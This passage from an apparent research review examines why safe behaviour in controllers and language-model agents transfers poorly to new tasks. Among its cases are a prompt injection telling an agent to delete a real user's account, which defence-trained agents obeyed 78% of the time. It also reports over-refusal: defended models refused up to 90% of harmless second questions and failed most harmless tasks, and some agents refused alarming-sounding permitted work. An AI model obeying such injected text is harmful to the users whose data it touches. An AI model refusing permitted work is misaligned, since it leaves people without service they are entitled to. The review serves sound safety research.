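The matrix $A$ describes how the system moves when left alone, $B$ the effect of the controller's action $u_t$, and $D$ the effect of an outside disturbance $w_t$. The penalty at each step is $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$, where the first term penalizes distance from the target and the second penalizes the effort of acting. Each task is defined by its matrix $Q$, while $R$ is the same for all tasks. The controller for a task is a matrix $K(Q)$, which gives the action $u_t = K(Q)\,x_t$.

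The "unsafe" controller $K_{\text{unsafe}}$ minimises the cost as if there were no disturbances. The "safe" one, $K_{\text{safe}}$, keeps the cost as low as possible relative to the strength of the worst disturbance, which control engineers call $H_\infty$-robustness. Theorem 1 compares their Lipschitz constants:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,\big(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\big)}\; \mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}) .$$

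Here $\|A\|$ is the spectral norm, the most that $A$ can stretch any vector. The alignment factor $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how close $A$, $B$ and $R$ come to their extreme values in the same direction. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The system settles quickly without control. Precisely, $\|A\| < 1 - 1/\big(1 + (\sqrt2 + \sqrt2\,\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)^{-1}\big)$.
- $A$, $B$ and $D$ are symmetric and commute with one another and with $R$, so the problem can be split into separate one-dimensional problems.
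- In at least one of the directions that determine $\alpha$, neither $A$ nor $D$ is zero.

If $\|B\| = \|R^{-1}\| = \alpha = 1$, the first assumption requires $\|A\|$ to be below about 0.26, and the fraction simplifies to $1/(6\|A\|)$. With $\|A\| = 0.1$, the safe controller's constant is at least 1.67 times the unsafe one's. With $\|A\| = 0.2$, the ratio is at least 0.83, so the safe controller could still change more gently than the unsafe one. The theorem shows a disadvantage for safety only when $\|A\|$ is below 1/6, and the guaranteed ratio grows without limit as $\|A\|$ approaches zero.

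The pattern seems to hold beyond the cases the proof covers. The researchers estimated the ratio for randomly generated systems, including 90 that they did not construct to meet the proof's assumptions, and the safe controller's constant was consistently larger.

### A steep slope can be short

A one-state system can be solved by hand. Let $B = D = R = 1$ and $A = 0.1$, let the task be a number $q$ between 0 and 1, and let the controller apply $u = -kx$. The unsafe controller's $k$ rises gradually with $q$, from 0 to about 0.05. The safe controller's $k$ equals $q/0.9$ until $q$ reaches 0.09, and stays at 0.1 after that. The steepest slope is 0.10 for the unsafe controller and 1.11 for the safe one, so the ratio is 11, compared with the theorem's guaranteed minimum of 1.67. With $A = 0.2$ the ratio is 6, although the theorem guarantees nothing for that value.

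But the safe controller is steep over only 9% of the range of tasks and constant over the rest, which makes it easier to learn than the unsafe one. The Lipschitz constant doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the steepest point.

A controller that always used $k = 0.1$ would require no information about the task. Its worst-case cost per unit of disturbance energy would exceed the optimum, which is 1.01 when $q = 1$, by at most 0.01. The best safe behaviour can therefore be hard to learn even when a nearly optimal version is trivial. A system with many dimensions may have no such shortcut, so the theorem needs experimental support.

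### Imitating safe and unsafe teachers

The researchers trained neural networks to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher, then compared their errors on familiar and new tasks in three settings.

The linear-control networks learned from 800 training tasks to steer ten-dimensional systems. In the second setting, a simulated quadcopter had two seconds to fly to a target. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another could withstand gusts with a force of up to a fifth of the aircraft's weight. The students trained on 30 targets and were tested on ten others.

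In the third setting, Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, created and updated customer records in a text-based simulation of a web browser. GPT-5.2 demonstrated 24 training tasks and six test tasks, with or without safety rules in its instructions. The rules required it to notify the user before saving personal data and to warn the user if a new contact had no phone number or email address, or before entering a suspicious value such as a nine-digit phone number. Llama was never given the rules and had to learn them from the demonstrations.

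In the first five rows of the table, a network that always outputs zero would have an error of 10,000. The last two rows give the percentage of actions that differ from the teacher's. The errors for familiar tasks come from states or trajectories held out of training.

| Setting and teacher | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear control, unsafe | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Linear control, safe | 2.16 | 4,018.10 |
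| Quadcopter, unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter, avoids forbidden cubes | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter, withstands gusts | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer records, unsafe | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Customer records, safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |

On familiar tasks, the students imitated safe and unsafe teachers about equally well. On new tasks, the language model's error rose by 9.5 points when it imitated the safe teacher and by 1.2 points when it imitated the unsafe one. Task skill didn't always transfer intact either, since the error of the quadcopter student that imitated the unsafe teacher rose about 75-fold.

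More data didn't remove the difference in linear control. In another version, the network trained on 64,000 tasks and saw the complete controller for each. Its error on new tasks was still 1,266 with the safe teacher, compared with 14 with the unsafe one.

### An imitation error may be harmless

The customer-records test counts an action as correct only if its text exactly matches the teacher's. The safety rules mostly require the agent to write messages to the user, so a student that gives the right warning in different words is marked wrong. The unsafe teacher rarely has to write such messages, so exact matching is a harsher test for the safe student.

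The size of this effect is unknown, but it could be large. The safe teacher took 9.9 actions per trajectory and the unsafe one 8.7. If the 1.2 extra actions are all warnings, they make up about 12% of the safe teacher's actions, more than enough to account for the whole 9.5-point rise. The student's harmful-action rate would have risen sharply if it left out those warnings, but might not have changed if it only reworded them. The researchers had written software that checks an agent's actions against the rules, but they report only the exact-match error for the students.

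The student's task was also harder than it needed to be. The same rules applied to every customer record, so a sentence in its instructions about ten-digit phone numbers would have covered the new tasks too. Developers often put such rules in a deployed agent's instructions, and deployed agents usually have far more than a billion parameters. A larger model may already be able to detect that a phone number is too short.

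### What changes when the agent learns from rewards

The Lipschitz constant depends on the behaviour to be learned, not on the training method, so an agent trained with step-level rewards would face the same difficulty if its target were the same optimal safe behaviour. More precise credit for each step wouldn't remove it, because the theorem already assumes perfect safety on the training tasks.

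But an agent trained with rewards doesn't usually have to reproduce one exact behaviour, as an imitator does, because any safe and useful action can earn the reward. The agent could learn a simpler policy, such as asking before every save, much as the one-dimensional controller can use $k = 0.1$ for every task. In the extreme case, a policy of always refusing has a Lipschitz constant of zero.

If the theory extends to language-model agents, blanket refusal should transfer more easily than finishing risky tasks safely. ReDiR fits this prediction, since it learned only to refuse and worked well with new tools, but its rivals transferred about as well.

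Safety can also transfer poorly outside imitation learning. In the diabetes experiment by Kwon and colleagues, seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patient's glucose in the healthy range 83–89% of the time, but only 74–78% of the time for new patients. Their average clinical risk rose from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6, above the limit of 5. The eighth algorithm's results barely changed, but it had kept even the training patient in range only 37% of the time.

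This doesn't show that safety transfers worse than skill, because keeping glucose in range is both the task and the safety goal. Each policy also trained on a single patient, and its inputs don't include the metabolic traits that distinguish patients. Without that information, a policy may fail on a new patient even if the right treatment changes only gradually from one patient to the next.

How well safe behaviour transfers also depends on the training method. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) found that agents that performed perfectly in their training environments could fail dangerously in new ones. In a gridworld, simple modifications to the training method significantly reduced catastrophes without any change to the task.

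### Do the positive results contradict the theory?

Agarwal and colleagues describe MOSAIC's results as "robust generalization across models, domains, and agentic settings". Even if every model had improved, the results would be consistent with the theory, which predicts only that safety transfers less well than skill. Testing that prediction would require measuring how much of the safety gain and how much of the skill gain remain after the same change of tools. Neither the MOSAIC study nor the ReDiR study allows this comparison.

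The positive results could also be examples of the remedy the Tel Aviv researchers propose, which is to represent tasks and their safety characteristics so that the relation between them is simpler. An email assistant that represented every request by who would receive what information could treat "forward the contracts" and "sync the contracts to a shared link" as nearly the same. A sharp change in wording might then produce only a small change in the representation.

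DRAFT is the most direct evidence for this idea. Its compressed summary let a judge work on a new dataset where ordinary training on the same data had failed. But the judge only had to recognise danger in finished trajectories, whereas an agent also has to find a safe way to do the task.

Ordinary tools may already provide part of such a representation. Kang and colleagues point out that most recent work on agent safety uses structured tools, whose names and arguments make the meaning of an action explicit. A call to `delete_file` is recognisable in almost any software, while the screen coordinates of a click don't show what it will do. Safety training that transfers well between sets of structured tools might therefore not transfer to agents that operate a graphical interface.

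More varied training could also help. In the lecture *Multi-Task Learning for Control*, Anderson (2026) argues that a system trained on one task can rely on accidental correlations, while training on several pushes it towards features useful for all of them. StepGuard's better results after more varied training fit this argument.

### Learning the look of an attack

Accidental correlations in the training data could also explain poor transfer. If every hostile instruction comes late in the prompt or contains words like "override", a model can do well in training by reacting to the position or the word. A model that does this will fail in new environments where the pattern doesn't hold, even if the right behaviour is simple.

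Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested this in two chat models trained with the injection defences StruQ and SecAlign. They put two harmless questions in one prompt and counted how often the model refused each. The table gives refusal rates in percent for MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

| Model and defence | First question | Second question |
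|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, none | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3, StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3, SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, none | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 |

The questions were equally harmless, so position alone must have caused the difference. Accuracy also fell. Llama-3 with StruQ answered only 5.0% of the second questions correctly, compared with 62.0% without the defence. The model may partly be applying the intended lesson too broadly, since training it to ignore instructions that come after the real one could also teach it to ignore a second question.

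Their test of individual words is harder to explain that way. Adding one word common in attacks, such as "sudo", to harmless prompts raised refusals by up to 50%, while adding an unrelated technical term had no such effect. On topics missing from the defence training, accuracy fell by up to 40%. These models used no tools and had supervised training, so the results show that safety training can produce such shortcuts, but not that step-level rewards do.

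Surface cues can also make an agent less safe than it was before training. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, describe an injected instruction to "demonstrate the account-deletion feature" by removing a real user. The undefended model refused, but the defence-trained one followed such instructions 78% of the time, apparently because they contained none of the usual attack words. The defence-trained agents also failed at the first step of 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the undefended model. They had not yet seen any tool output, so they must have been reacting to the task itself.

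### Is the necessary information missing?

Li and Zhao argue that no training can make a model's actions safe. Whether a deletion is harmful depends on what the user has authorised and where the instruction came from. They think the text the model reads contains neither, so training can teach only surface cues. They want software outside the model to store the user's permissions and check every action against them.

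Li and Zhao's example doesn't fit the strongest form of this claim. The undefended model refused the account deletion after reading the same text, so the text contained enough information to justify a refusal. A developer can also write the user's permissions into the agent's instructions and label tool outputs as untrusted. Li and Zhao's argument is more convincing for permissions that nobody has written down, though they rely largely on studies by their own group.

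Other results suggest that missing information is only part of the problem. Agents in the AGENTBOUNDARY tests refused permitted tasks that sounded alarming, and agents in the SCARBench tests broke rules that were still in their context. In both cases, the text the agents read contained the information they needed.

A model's caution can also depend on whether it can act. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) kept the prompts, rules and sampling settings fixed and changed only whether the model had working tools. Adding the tools substantially changed how safely the models behaved in simulated financial transactions. The task stayed the same, so the change can't be explained by safe behaviour varying sharply between tasks.

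These explanations call for different fixes. If agents rely on surface cues, it should help to train them on matched examples that share a cue but need different actions, as it did for StepGuard's judge. If permissions are missing from the input, supplying them should help without retraining. If safe behaviour changes sharply between similar tasks, neither fix would be enough, and developers would need more training tasks around those changes or a representation in which behaviour changes less sharply.
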